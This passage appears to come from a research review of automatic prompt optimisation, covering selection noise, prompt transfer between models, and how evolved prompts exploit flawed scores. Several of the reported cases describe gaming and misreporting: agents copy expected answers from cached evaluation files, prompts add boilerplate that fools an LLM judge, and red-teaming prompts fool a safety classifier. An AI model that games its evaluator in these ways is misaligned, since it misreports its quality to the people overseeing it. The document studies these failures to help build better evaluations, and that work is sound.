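| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 81.5 | −0.6 | −6.2 | −2.1 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 82.2 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −2.4 |
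| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 85.2 | +5.6 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 82.8 | +7.6 | +3.6 | +4.0 |

GEPA helped both models on mathematics but neither on HotpotQA, where it returned the one-line seed prompt unchanged for Qwen. Agrawal and colleagues measured a 20-point gain on HotpotQA, but the two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Agrawal's system had to search Wikipedia. Giummarra's models received ten paragraphs, two of which held the relevant facts, so advice about writing a second search query couldn't help them.

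Even the gain in mathematics may owe little to better mathematical reasoning. Giummarra and colleagues checked every question on which DeepSeek's mark changed. With GEPA's prompt, 18 answers went from being marked wrong to being marked right, and 4 went the other way. In 12 of the 18, the model had originally used up its limit of 4,096 tokens without giving a final answer. In the other six, its original answer was equivalent to the correct one but in a form that the marking program rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. Giummarra and colleagues found no case in which the evolved prompt had corrected faulty reasoning. Finishing within the limit still helps anyone who works under the same limit, but the six changes of format help only if the user's software needs that exact format.

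The team also repeated the whole Qwen experiment. Three of the four searches produced a different prompt or skill the second time. GEPA's gain on MATH-500 was 4.8 points in the first run and 7.6 in the second, and SkillOpt's loss on HotpotQA grew from 0.3 to 3.2 points. Server trouble explains some of these differences, because 40 of the 250 mathematics questions got no response under the one-line prompt in the first run. The rest could come from chance in the search, but two runs are too few to measure its effect.

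### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a search compares k prompts that all have a true accuracy of 60%. It tests each on n examples and returns the one with the highest score. On average, luck will put the winner's score above its true accuracy by about

```
excess ≈ c_k × sqrt( 0.6 × 0.4 / n )
```

The square root is the standard error of one measured accuracy. The factor c_k is the average value of the largest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for five draws, 1.87 for twenty and 2.04 for thirty. In percentage points, this gives:

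| Prompts compared | 50 examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 12.9 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 30 | 14.2 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

These prompts are all equally good, yet if a search tested twenty of them on fifty examples, the best accuracy found would typically be about 73%. Thirty is a realistic number of prompts, since *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) ran GEPA with 30 full validations per search. Halving the error takes four times as many examples.

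Real searches inflate scores somewhat less than the table suggests. Related prompts tend to fail on the same examples, so their scores rise and fall together. If half of the variance is common to all the prompts, every figure in the table shrinks by about 30%.

Giummarra and colleagues made a similar estimate from their own data. They took the differences between the winning prompt and the seed on each example, centred them on zero and randomly flipped their signs to simulate candidates no better than the seed. They recorded the best of k such candidates and repeated this 20,000 times. For SkillOpt on MATH-500 with DeepSeek, which compared 20 candidates on 50 examples, the typical gain from luck alone was 6.2 points. The actual gain was 6.0 points in the search and 0.4 on the held-out set. GEPA compared three candidates on 100 examples, for which the gain from luck alone was typically 1.9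 points and exceeded 4.9 in one run out of twenty. Its actual gain, on a combined measure of accuracy, format and reliability, was 6.0 points in the search and 4.4 on the held-out set.

Luck does not explain every failure. On HotpotQA with Qwen, SkillOpt's selection score rose from 62.0 to 77.6, too large a gain on 100 examples to be selection noise alone, but its held-out score ended 3.2 points below that of the one-line prompt. The one-line prompt scored 82.2 on the held-out set, far above the 62.0 at which SkillOpt began, so the search and the final test probably measured slightly different things. The accepted edit may have fixed a weakness that the one-line prompt never had.

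### Memorised answers and noisy selection

A prompt can also fit its examples by containing their answers. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tried to separate this from selection noise. Their agent searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The score is zero if the answer is wrong, and otherwise depends on whether the citations are real, are relevant and support the claims. GEPA had 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks. The held-out set had 500 tasks and shared no topics with either.

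On the validation tasks, the score rose from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the held-out tasks, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107), which is about 39% of the validation gain. The evolved prompts raised the score on 287 of the 500 tasks and lowered it on 147. Three searches from different random seeds all produced significant held-out gains, averaging 0.107, so the improvement was real.

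By word count, nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of answers to training questions. To test whether these answers caused the gap, Lumer and colleagues scored the prompt on the same 24 training questions and on 96 new questions about the same topics. The answers did not raise the reward, even on the questions they came from, though anyone who had only read the prompt would probably have blamed them.

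Selection noise could explain most of the gap between the validation and held-out gains. The confidence interval implies that the change on a single task has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. GEPA chose among six revisions, and if all six were equally good, the best-scoring one would appear about 0.08 better than it really was. Adding this to the held-out gain gives an expected validation gain of about 0.16. The observed gain was 0.20, a difference small enough to be chance, although the calculation ignores the dependence between successive revisions.

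The kind of feedback affected whether the gains carried over. When the optimizer model received only a total score instead of separate comments on each part of it, the evolved prompt lowered the held-out score instead of raising it. This result comes from two searches per type of feedback, so it needs repeating. Lumer and colleagues also wrote out the main advice from the evolved prompt by hand, and their version reproduced most of the gain. A person could evidently have written the useful part of the prompt, though the search had to find it first.

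Doing well on the training examples is even weaker evidence. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which varies the examples that the optimizer model learns from, reports that improvements on those examples do not reliably raise the best validation score. Its method still produced positive average gains on new examples in all three benchmarks where this was measured.

### Very small sets of examples

The same error affects prompts for LLM judges. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rates code quality on a five-point scale. After its prompt was tuned on 15 code directories, the judge gave the exact reference score on 80% of them, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

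Those percentages correspond to 12 of 15 directories and 28 of 54. If the prompt still matched the same 12, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. A judge with a true match rate of 52% has about a 2.5% chance of matching at least 12 of 15. Across twenty such prompts with independent results, the chance that at least one reaches 12 is about 40%. A prompt can therefore score misleadingly well on 15 cases even if the optimizer model's reasoning is sound.

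Some of the drop may also be due to how the directories were labelled. Senior engineers scored the 15 tuning directories, while a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The judge may have agreed less with that model than it would have with engineers. Across all 54 directories, the original prompt had already matched on 46.3%, so tuning produced a net gain of only three directories.

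Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, reports a much larger failure. The experiment tested GPT-4o-mini on hard arithmetic word problems, with 30 for training and 50 for testing, and ran each search with five random seeds. GEPA's evolved prompts averaged only 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the plain seed prompt and 70.0% for a fixed prompt that told the model how to reason step by step. MAGE, Singh's extension of GEPA with a memory of earlier searches and an adaptive evaluator, averaged 46.4%. Singh concludes that with so few examples, choosing a good starting prompt matters more than choosing an optimizer.

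Singh attributes GEPA's fall to overfitting, but the figures fit that explanation poorly. In the one run reported in detail, the starting prompt scored 33.3% on the training problems and GEPA raised this to 40.0%. GEPA's test average of 34.0% is only slightly lower. The starting prompt's test score of 62.4% is the odd figure, at nearly twice its training score. Either the training problems were much harder or the program scored the fixed prompts differently from the evolved ones. Singh also used a personal reimplementation of GEPA with only three rounds, and says some of the training figures need verification. The size of the fall therefore deserves little weight.

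The comparison among fixed prompts is safer. Step-by-step instructions beat the plain seed prompt by 7.6 points without any search, so a study that starts from a weak seed prompt can credit its optimizer with gains that ordinary prompt writing would have delivered. When one version of MAGE considered five candidates per round instead of three, its average rose from 39.3% to 55.6%, but the standard deviation across seeds rose from 4.7 to 17.5 points. A single run of that version could therefore score far above or below its average.

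### Moving a prompt to another model

Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had evolved on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score across the six benchmarks rose by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About half of the 9.00-point gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose from 38.00 to 65.67. On HoVer, the transferred prompts scored higher than those evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini, 54.67 against 51.67. They helped much less on mathematics, adding 3.34 points on AIME and 1.11 on LiveBench-Math, where the prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini added 10.00 and 5.93. A prompt that explains the purpose of a second search query probably helps any model that has to write one, while advice based on one model's mathematical mistakes may not suit another.

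Tests with more models give mixed results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) evaluated 49 pairings in which one model solved chess puzzles with a prompt optimised for another. Average scores rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Only one model produced a prompt that helped all seven others, by 0.18 to 3.10 points. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tried every pairing of 11 models on 400 items from ANLI, a test of whether a statement follows from a passage. Transfer lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, and moving a prompt from one model to another often had a different effect from moving one in the opposite direction.

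A prompt tuned on one model can make another perform much worse. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tested prompts for correcting grammar with as few edits as possible. Qwen3-8B scored 50.74 before optimisation and 52.28 with a prompt tuned on itself. With a prompt tuned on Google's Gemini, it scored 23.64 because it left most errors uncorrected. Other transfers in the same study worked well. The chess paper cites earlier findings that prompts transfer better from small models to large ones than from large to small. The Gemini result and GEPA's 9-point gain both fit that pattern, although two cases are weak evidence.

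Whether a prompt transfers may also depend on which part of it the search changed. *APO-DD* (2026) optimised prompts on Qwen3.5-9B for separating a group chat into its individual conversations, then tested them on Gemma-4-12B without further tuning. Prompts with optimised task instructions matched or beat the seed on Gemma. Most prompts with an optimised presentation of the chat did worse than the seed there, although they had consistently helped Qwen. A developer who replaces the executor model therefore needs to check that an evolved prompt still beats the seed on the new model.

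## How evolved prompts exploit the score

Testing on a held-out set exposes memorised answers and lucky scores. But if the same flawed evaluator scores the outputs, a prompt that exploits the flaw will still appear to have improved.

The most detailed record of such exploits in prompt search is Wahi's field report, which draws on several months of automatic searches for contract review, compliance checks and ratings of code quality. It is one author's account of private systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The ten test suites hold between 9 and 100 cases, and most hold fewer than 20. All the models came from one family, and each pass rate comes from a single run. Wahi also found the failures while doing other work, not through a systematic search. The report is therefore decent evidence that these exploits happen, but not of how often, and its percentages are rough.

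### Boilerplate in the words the judge rewards

In the compliance suites, each case is a contract clause. A human reviewer has decided whether the clause breaks a policy, marked the offending passage and written a reason. The agent does the same three things and gets a separate score for each. An LLM judge scores the agent's reason by deciding whether it means the same as the reviewer's.

That judge depended too much on certain standard terms. In one case, the agent and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The agent objected that the contractor did not control the target, while the reviewer objected that the document was the wrong type of contract for it. The judge failed the agent because the agent's explanation lacked a standard phrase.

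The optimizer model rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of the terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Wahi says the agent's precision in finding defects did not change, but gives no figures for it.

The pass rates before and after the change probably cover different cases. Among sets of up to 100 cases, only a set of 65 could produce both percentages, and none of the ten suites has 65 cases. Some of the new passes may also have been deserved, since the judge had been failing correct explanations because they lacked the right words. But once a preamble can earn a pass, the pass is much weaker evidence about the reasoning that follows, and further search is under little pressure to improve that reasoning.

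### A deleted rubric that lowered the error

A search can evolve a judge's prompt as well as an agent's. Wahi's code-quality judge gives ratings from 1 to 5, and the search's objective is to reduce the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's ratings and human ratings.

In an early prototype, the optimizer model returned a prompt that replaced the entire scoring rubric with a short placeholder. The placeholder looks like shorthand for a long passage left unchanged, so the deletion was probably an accident. Without the rubric, the judge wrote ordinary prose and left out the rating fields. The program that read its output caught the resulting errors without reporting them and filled in a 3 for every rating. On average, the human ratings were slightly closer to 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The selection step then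 chose the broken prompt.

A toy version with four repositories shows how a useless judge can beat a useful one:

| Repository | Human rating | Working judge | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The working judge ranks the repositories correctly but rates each one a point too high, so subtracting 1 from its ratings would make them match the human ratings. The flat 3 contains no information about the repositories, and no adjustment could turn it into a ranking, yet it has half the working judge's error. It also matches the human rating exactly on two of the four repositories, while the working judge matches on none, so choosing the judge with more exact matches would also be a mistake.

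In the real figures, the original judge had an error of 0.96. If a flat 3 has an error of 0.92, the judge was already doing slightly worse than a constant answer before the search began. Scoring a constant answer first would have shown this. Wahi gives two accounts of how the broken prompt was found. One passage credits a human audit alone, while a later table counts the incident among the rejections by automatic checks.

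### Correct rules removed to match a wrong label

A search can also go wrong when the evaluator works but the answer key contains mistakes. In Wahi's system, a program converted reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular string in each record's metadata. When the string was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer's comment plainly called it a violation. In this way, an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses received a compliant label.

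The agent correctly pointed out the missing clauses, but the judge marked this finding as a false alarm because it didn't match the label. The search then treated the correct finding as an error, and the optimizer model deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. With the new prompt, the agent's findings matched the labels better even though it was worse at its job.

Unlike the boilerplate prompt, which scored higher without doing better work, this one scored higher because it did worse work. More examples might not have helped, because a labelling program can make the same mistake in every set. A person comparing the old and new prompts would notice that the rules had been removed. But if the explanation was that the rules had caused false alarms, the edit might look reasonable to anyone who didn't check the contract.

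### Answers read from cached files

In early runs, Wahi's agents could read files, and their working folders still held results from earlier evaluations. Some agents listed the files, opened the old results, found the expected answer for the current case and copied it. One agent's recorded reasoning includes "We will output this exact string."

On a suite of 47 contract cases, these runs scored 100%. After Wahi removed the file tools and the old results, the same agent scored 68.1%, or 32 cases. Six suites showed the same pattern, with 100% in every exploited run and between 35.3% and 88.9% in the clean ones. A mistake in one of the 47 cases revealed the exploit. Its answer key listed a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no agent would flag by honestly analysing the contract.

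The difference between 100% and 68.1% may overstate the cheating slightly. In one set-up without tools, four cases timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to read a reference file, and all four passed after a change to the prompt. If any clean run had the same problem, the agent would have failed some cases it could have handled.

This exploit comes from the executor model and its tools, while the other three changed the text of a prompt. An auditor who read the agent's instructions line by line would find nothing wrong, because the cheating happened during the run. It also ruins the search in a different way, because if every prompt scores 100%, the scores can't show which prompt is better. The two kinds of exploit can combine if a prompt edit turns one agent's shortcut into a standing instruction. Wahi's automatic checks rejected three proposed edits that could have done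 this by telling an agent to read files or run commands.

### A score that favours guessing

Some scores encourage bad behaviour even when the evaluator works as designed and the labels are correct. Giummarra and colleagues gave GEPA this score for HotpotQA:

```
score = 0.45 × F1 + 0.20 × format + 0.20 × exact match + 0.15 × call succeeded
```

F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer. The format mark goes to any non-empty answer of up to 120 characters. A correct short answer therefore scores 1.00, an empty answer from a successful call scores 0.15, and a short guess with no correct words scores 0.35. If a guess has probability q of being exactly right and otherwise shares no words with the reference, its expected score is

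```
0.35 + 0.65 × q
```

A guess scores higher than an empty answer even when q is zero. It also scores higher than a short "I don't know", which gets 0.35, whenever q is above zero. If the executor model sometimes leaves answers blank, a search that optimises this score will tend to keep an instruction to guess. Scoring by F1 alone would have a similar effect, because an empty answer gets 0 and a guess can't score lower.

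Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the intended goal. In HotpotQA, the supplied paragraphs contain the answer, so a guess does little harm. For a user asking about a medicine or a contract, a wrong answer may be much worse than none. Suppose that user values a right answer at 1, a blank at 0 and a wrong answer at −1. Guessing then helps only if q, the chance that the guess is right, is above one half. At q = 0.2, a guess is worth −0.6 to the user, but its expected score is 0.48, over three times that of a blank.

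GEPA's successful mathematics prompt for DeepSeek is a milder example of a prompt fitted to the score. The first revision added instructions to output only the boxed answer and to prefer exact values to decimals, and the validation score rose from 0.859 to 0.868. The second specified how to write the letter of a multiple-choice answer and added reminders about particular areas of mathematics, and the score rose to 0.919.

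### Adversarial prompts that fooled their evaluator

In Wahi's cases, the search was meant to make an agent or judge more useful. The same thing can happen when researchers deliberately search for harmful prompts. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. One comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on Rainbow Teaming, a program that evolves prompts intended to make a language model give unsafe responses. Developers can use such prompts to find weaknesses before attackers do.

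The program keeps an archive of one prompt for each kind of attack, and a new prompt replaces the current one if it scores higher. In the first version, a prompt's score was the probability that a classifier assigned to the model's response being unsafe.

As mutations accumulated, the prompts became very unlike ordinary text. Some made the target model respond unsafely. Others led the classifier to label harmless responses as unsafe, and the search kept those too, so the archive filled with attacks that did not work. A false high score can keep a genuine attack out of its place in the archive for the rest of the search.

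Samvelyan's team replaced the classifier with a judge that compares responses instead of scoring each one alone. He says the judge was more resistant to the problem, but the account includes no figures for either version.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar failure in ACES, a program that generates programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another labelled the skills each one required. In a run that began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding comments that listed skills such as tree traversal as requirements, even when the code was a simple script. The second model copied these skills into its labels, so the collection appeared far more varied than it was. The developers fixed this by removing the comments before labelling. As with the boilerplate in Wahi's compliance prompt, the evaluator gave credit for a description of good work without checking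 the work.

### EvoPrompt as a loophole finder

Laws and contracts also reward some outcomes and penalise others, and they have gaps. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether optimisation would find such gaps in 72 simulated institutions. In each one, a language model reads a set of rules and a list of what earns points, then writes a plan to score as many points as possible, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second model works out the plan's consequences and counts the points.

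For 32 of the institutions, Liu and colleagues used real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. One covers airline fares, where a traveller can sometimes save money by booking a connecting flight and leaving at the connection. Airlines have added rules against this. If a plan uses a gap that a removed amendment had closed, the method has rediscovered a real loophole.

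One of their methods was EvoPrompt, with a change. The population consisted of plans instead of prompts, and the language model combined and mutated those. This is therefore evidence about evolutionary search over text in general, and only indirect evidence about system prompts. Each method had 60 attempts per institution. The results on the real regulations were:

| Method | Removed amendments matched | Plans that matched an amendment | Feasibility (1–4) | Severity (1–4) |
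|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 53.75% | 84.34% | not reported | not reported |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 78.73% | 1.91 | 2.95 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 2.80 | 1.93 |

EvoPrompt rediscovered over half of the known loopholes without changing any weights. Sixty independent samples from the same model did equally well, so evolution added little to the total. But it did find loopholes sooner, with EvoPrompt's first plan matching 43% of the amendments on average, compared with 34% for independent sampling.

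Reinforcement learning found more loopholes than EvoPrompt, and its plans were more realistic. Liu and colleagues think EvoPrompt's high severity ratings come from invented institutional details. If so, the search may have exploited the simulator as well as the rules, because an unworkable plan can still score points if the simulating model accepts its premises. On the 20 artificial institutions with planted loopholes, the two methods were nearly level, at 52.39% for EvoPrompt and 51.95% for reinforcement learning. When the researchers moved the same institutions to fictional worlds, EvoPrompt led 59.49% to 52.10%. The advantage of changing the model's weights, as reinforcement learning does, therefore depended on the setting.

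A language model also matched plans to amendments. Its labels agreed with those of human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs, so that part of the measurement is reasonably sound.

### The gap between two averages

In a separate theoretical paper, Wahi describes all of these failures as a gap between two averages, the expected score Ĵ and the expected true quality J. For a complete system π, meaning a model together with its prompt, the gap is

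```
g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)
```

The gap between score and quality is meaningful only if both use the same scale. In the run with cached answers, the average score was 1.000 and the clean pass rate was 0.681, so the gap was about 0.319. To separate exploitation from error that was there from the start, Wahi subtracts the original system's gap, g(π₀).

The definition can be rearranged as Ĵ = J + g, so a search that maximises Ĵ can raise it by improving the work or by widening the gap, and a point from either counts the same. Which of these happens depends on what the search can reach and which improvement is easier to find. For the compliance judge, a preamble was probably easier to find than a better way of reading contracts.

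Wahi compares three ways of changing a system's behaviour: training its weights, sampling several outputs and selecting the best, and rewriting its prompt. Rewriting the prompt can seem the safest because it changes the least. It may add only a dozen words to a fixed model, while training can adjust billions of weights. A mathematical result appears to support this view.

Measure the change in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence d, which compares the probabilities of outputs before and after. It is the average, over the new system's outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. If the score's errors lie in a range of width M, then

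```
| g(π) − g(π₀) |  ≤  M × sqrt( d / 2 )
```

The proof has two steps. First, changing a distribution changes the average of a quantity with range M by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most sqrt(d/2). So a system whose behaviour barely changes can't exploit the score much more than before. If d = 0.02 and M = 1, for example, the gap can grow by at most 0.1.

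### Why a small edit can reach a large exploit

The bound applies to changes in behaviour, which can be large even when the edit is short. Suppose a model opens one in a thousand explanations with a certain preamble, and a new line in its prompt makes it do so every time. The divergence is then at least ln(1000), or about 6.9. The bound is already uninformative at d = 2, where it allows the gap to grow by the full range M. One sentence can shift the whole distribution of answers this much because it is in the executor model's context for every answer.

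If a system draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score, the divergence is at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for 16 samples. No comparable formula links the number of words in a prompt edit to the change in behaviour. Limiting the length of edits may still be useful, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the divergence.

A small change in behaviour isn't always safer than a large one either. Wahi gives an example with three outputs, each with probability 1/3. All three have a true quality of 0, but the evaluator mistakenly gives the second a score of 1, so the gap between the average score and the average true quality starts at 0.333. One method changes the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. The divergence is 0.280, and the gap falls to 0.150 because the second output has become less likely. Another method changes them to 0.333, 0.400 and 0.267. The divergence is only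 0.013, about a twentieth as large, but the gap rises to 0.400 because the second output has become more likely.

A larger example shows when a restricted method offers protection. There are five possible outputs and two alternative scores:

| Output | Original probability | True quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
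| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while score B overrates a, the most common one. The original system has an average true quality of 0.309. Wahi optimises it against each score using two methods. The flexible method can adjust each output's probability separately, while the restricted method can only shift probability up or down the list in a fixed pattern. The flexible method roughly represents training weights and the restricted one rewriting a prompt, though real prompts may not behave this way.

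Under score A, the flexible method first raises true quality to 0.666, then pushes too far towards d and e and ends at 0.398. The restricted method can't concentrate on those two outputs and ends at 0.603. Under score B, the restricted method ends with a true quality of 0.042 and an average score of 0.870. The flexible method has a true quality of 0.095 at its strongest setting, so the restricted method does more damage in this case. These end points depend on how hard each method pushes, but the example shows that a restriction helps only if it keeps the search away from the evaluator's errors. If an error concerns something the model already does often, a small push is enough to exploit it.

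One argument that training is more dangerous than prompting does hold. If training can produce every behaviour that a prompt can, and others besides, then its worst possible gap is at least as large as prompting's, though a search may never find it. Liu and colleagues report that in a simulation of social-media engagement, reinforcement learning reached a score 25 times higher than repeated prompting. Wahi warns against treating this as a general ratio, since it comes from one example. Prompting may turn out to be safer for a particular task and evaluator, but someone has to show where the evaluator's errors lie, and measuring how little the prompt has changed does not reveal them.

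### Better-grounded scores

If the score is at fault, the obvious fix is to improve it. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) try to do this with prompt evolution itself. An agent can write a polished message saying that it has booked a flight when the booking failed, and an LLM judge may believe the message. Their method, RubricForge, uses GEPA to evolve the judge's rubric against records of what really happened.

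The researchers first collected transcripts of agents attempting tasks, along with the true result of each attempt. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a program checks whether the final state of the database is correct. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a program measures how well the purchase fits the request. GEPA then searched for the rubric that made the judge's verdicts best match these results. The judge used the finished rubric to mark new transcripts, without access to the database or shop. Its weights stayed fixed, and the same 7-billion-parameter model served as both agent and judge.

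Compared with a general rubric written by hand, the false-pass rate on τ-bench, which measures how often the judge accepts a failed attempt, fell from 0.173 to 0.115. Quinn and colleagues describe this as a fall of roughly half, but it is one third. It comes from three transcripts, and the rates are consistent with a fall from nine false passes to six among 52. The two judges agreed on every other τ-bench transcript. If neither rubric were better, three disagreements would all favour the same one a quarter of the time. Quinn and colleagues accept that the gain in overall agreement is not statistically significant (p = 0.248) and present the lower false-pass rate as the main result. But the same three transcripts produce both gains, so the evidence for the lower false-pass rate is just as weak.

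On WebShop, RubricForge ranked the purchases slightly better than the handwritten rubric did, with a rank correlation of 0.410 against 0.370. But the handwritten rubric's scores were closer to the true ones, and that difference was significant.

RubricForge provides some evidence that evolving a rubric against real outcomes can make a judge harder to fool, but its experiment tests the judge on transcripts from agents that were not trying to satisfy it. In a prompt search, the optimizer model would keep producing new prompts, and the judge's mistakes would determine which ones survive. A judge that wrongly accepts six failures among ordinary transcripts may accept many more once a search has selected for prompts that reproduce what those six have in common. Testing whether the evolved rubric is harder to exploit would require running the same search against both rubrics and comparing the true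 results.

Other attempts to improve a judge have had mixed results. In Wahi's code-quality work, four rounds of rubric changes, including stricter definitions and limits on the rating for known defects, never raised the rate of exact agreement above its starting point. The net gain of three directories came entirely from a sixth version, which made the judge write its reasons before its rating. That gain is too small to show that the order of the output matters more than the rubric.

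Grounding also shifts some trust from the judge to the records. If the program that labelled the agreement without tax clauses had supplied RubricForge's outcomes, GEPA would have evolved a rubric that repeated the program's mistake. A database check avoids that error, but it covers only what the database records. An agent that makes the right booking but gives the customer false information about refunds would still pass.

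## What happens to safety when the score includes it or leaves it out

A score can be accurate and still leave out something users care about. If a search measures only how often a model classifies film reviews correctly, a prompt loses nothing by also making the model more willing to help with fraud. Selection can change that willingness even though nobody measures it. Suppose the program draws parents in proportion to their scores s, as EvoPrompt does, and u is an unscored property, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. Then, on average,

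```
mean u among parents = mean u in the population + Cov(s, u) / (mean s)
```

This result is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The covariance Cov(s, u) is negative when high-scoring prompts tend to have low u. If one prompt has 80% accuracy and 70% refusals, and another has 60% accuracy and 90% refusals, the average refusal rate is 80% in the population and 78.6% among the parents. That small drop can build up over many rounds. If the covariance is zero, selection neither raises nor lowers u on average, but u still drifts as rewrites add and delete sentences.

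Sinha, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Safest*, measured the safety of prompts from four earlier methods that had optimised only task performance. They sent the model 150 harmful requests under each prompt and used a safety classifier to mark the replies. On an orthography task, the share of safe replies was 30.0% for APE, 36.0% for InstructZero, 40.7% for PhaseEvo and 63.0% for Promptbreeder. On sentiment analysis, Promptbreeder's prompt reached 100%. These results show that safety can vary widely when the search doesn't score it. The comparison does not include the seed prompts, so it can't show whether the searches lowered safety.

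### How a weighted sum can hide a leak

The simplest way to include a second goal is to add it to the score with a weight. PUPA, the privacy benchmark from the GEPA experiments, has two goals, good answers and little leakage of personal details. With weight w on quality, the total is

```
total = w × quality + (1 − w) × (1 − leakage)
```

GEPA raised the PUPA score of Qwen3 8B from 80.82 to 91.85, but the score combines quality and leakage, so it doesn't show how much each changed. If the two parts have equal weight, either of two hypothetical cases would produce the published totals. In the first, quality stays at 83.7% while leakage falls from 22.1% to zero. In the second, quality rises from 65% to 97%, but leakage also rises, from 3.4% to 13.3%. A user with medical records to protect would accept only the first.

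The weight w determines how much extra leakage a gain in quality can offset. At w = 0.5, one extra point of quality offsets one extra point of leakage, and at w = 0.8 it offsets four. GEPA's separate feedback on leaks helps the optimizer model write better instructions, but if selection uses only the total score, a prompt that leaks more can still be chosen for its higher quality. A fixed limit on leakage would rule out prompts that exceed it, whatever their quality, provided the test for leaks is reliable.

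### A front over objectives

The Pareto selection described earlier for GEPA keeps prompts that do best on different examples. A front over objectives compares prompts on different goals instead, and the two can disagree about which prompts to keep. Suppose three PUPA prompts have the same quality and leakage on every task:

| Prompt | Quality | Leakage | Equal-weight total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.825 |
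| Y | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.800 |
| Z | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.790 |

GEPA's front compares the totals task by task. X has the highest total on every task, so the program removes Y and Z, including the only prompt that never leaks. A front over objectives keeps all three, because none beats another on both quality and leakage. Z is a compromise that no weighted sum would select, because either X or Y has a higher total whatever the weight.

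Baumann and Kramer (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization of Large Language Model Prompts for Balancing Sentiments*, made an early use of such a front that was unrelated to safety. They evolved prompts for short stories that combined two opposed emotions, such as love and anger, and a classifier scored each story for both emotions. They measured the front by its hypervolume, the area of the two-score plot that the prompts dominate. The classifier's scores for all emotions sum to one, so ten prompts can reach a hypervolume of at most about 0.45. Surprise and fear averaged 0.41 with the better of two selection rules, but love and anger averaged only 0.20. For love and anger, most prompts on the front produced one emotion strongly and the other hardly at all. Searching for a front therefore doesn't guarantee good compromises, but it can show a developer when they are scarce.

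Later work applied the idea to more practical goals. *MOPrompt* (2025) trades prompt length against error rate, and Singh's MAGE scores prompts on accuracy, length and safety. Singh found that with three candidates per round, accuracy varied too little for the Pareto front to guide selection, but five candidates were enough.

Someone still has to choose one prompt from the Pareto front to deploy. *PRECEPT* (2026) chooses by 0.7 × success rate + 0.3 × step efficiency. The final choice therefore depends on weights again, though a person can look at the alternatives before applying them.

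### The alternating scheme of 2024

Sinha and colleagues thought Pareto methods required too much computation, so their method, SoS, worked on one goal at a time.

1. The optimizer model writes variations of a simple starting prompt.
2. For one goal, it reads cases where the current prompts failed, suggests a remedy and writes new prompts. This repeats until the best candidate's weighted score improves by no more than 0.01.
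3. It does the same for the other goal, starting from the prompts that survived.
4. It crosses the surviving prompts, and the program ranks the results by a weighted sum.

Between steps, the program kept a prompt if it had the best score on one goal among prompts with similar scores on the other. The threshold for "similar" was 0.00001, so in practice the scores had to be equal. The program could therefore keep a prompt even if another scored better on both goals.

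With equal weights, SoS brought safe replies on the orthography task to 93.3%, but its accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 72.0% for PhaseEvo. On a task about classifying animals, it reached 99.0% accuracy and 99.3% safe replies, so the trade-off was not universal. The five orthography prompts that SoS returned show how much depends on the weights. One was no better than another on either goal. For the other four, the last column gives the weight on accuracy at which each would rank first:

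| Accuracy | Safe replies | Weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 61.0% | 93.3% | below 0.52 |
| 64.0% | 90.0% | 0.52 to 0.65 |
| 68.0% | 82.7% | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| 69.0% | 80.0% | above 0.73 |

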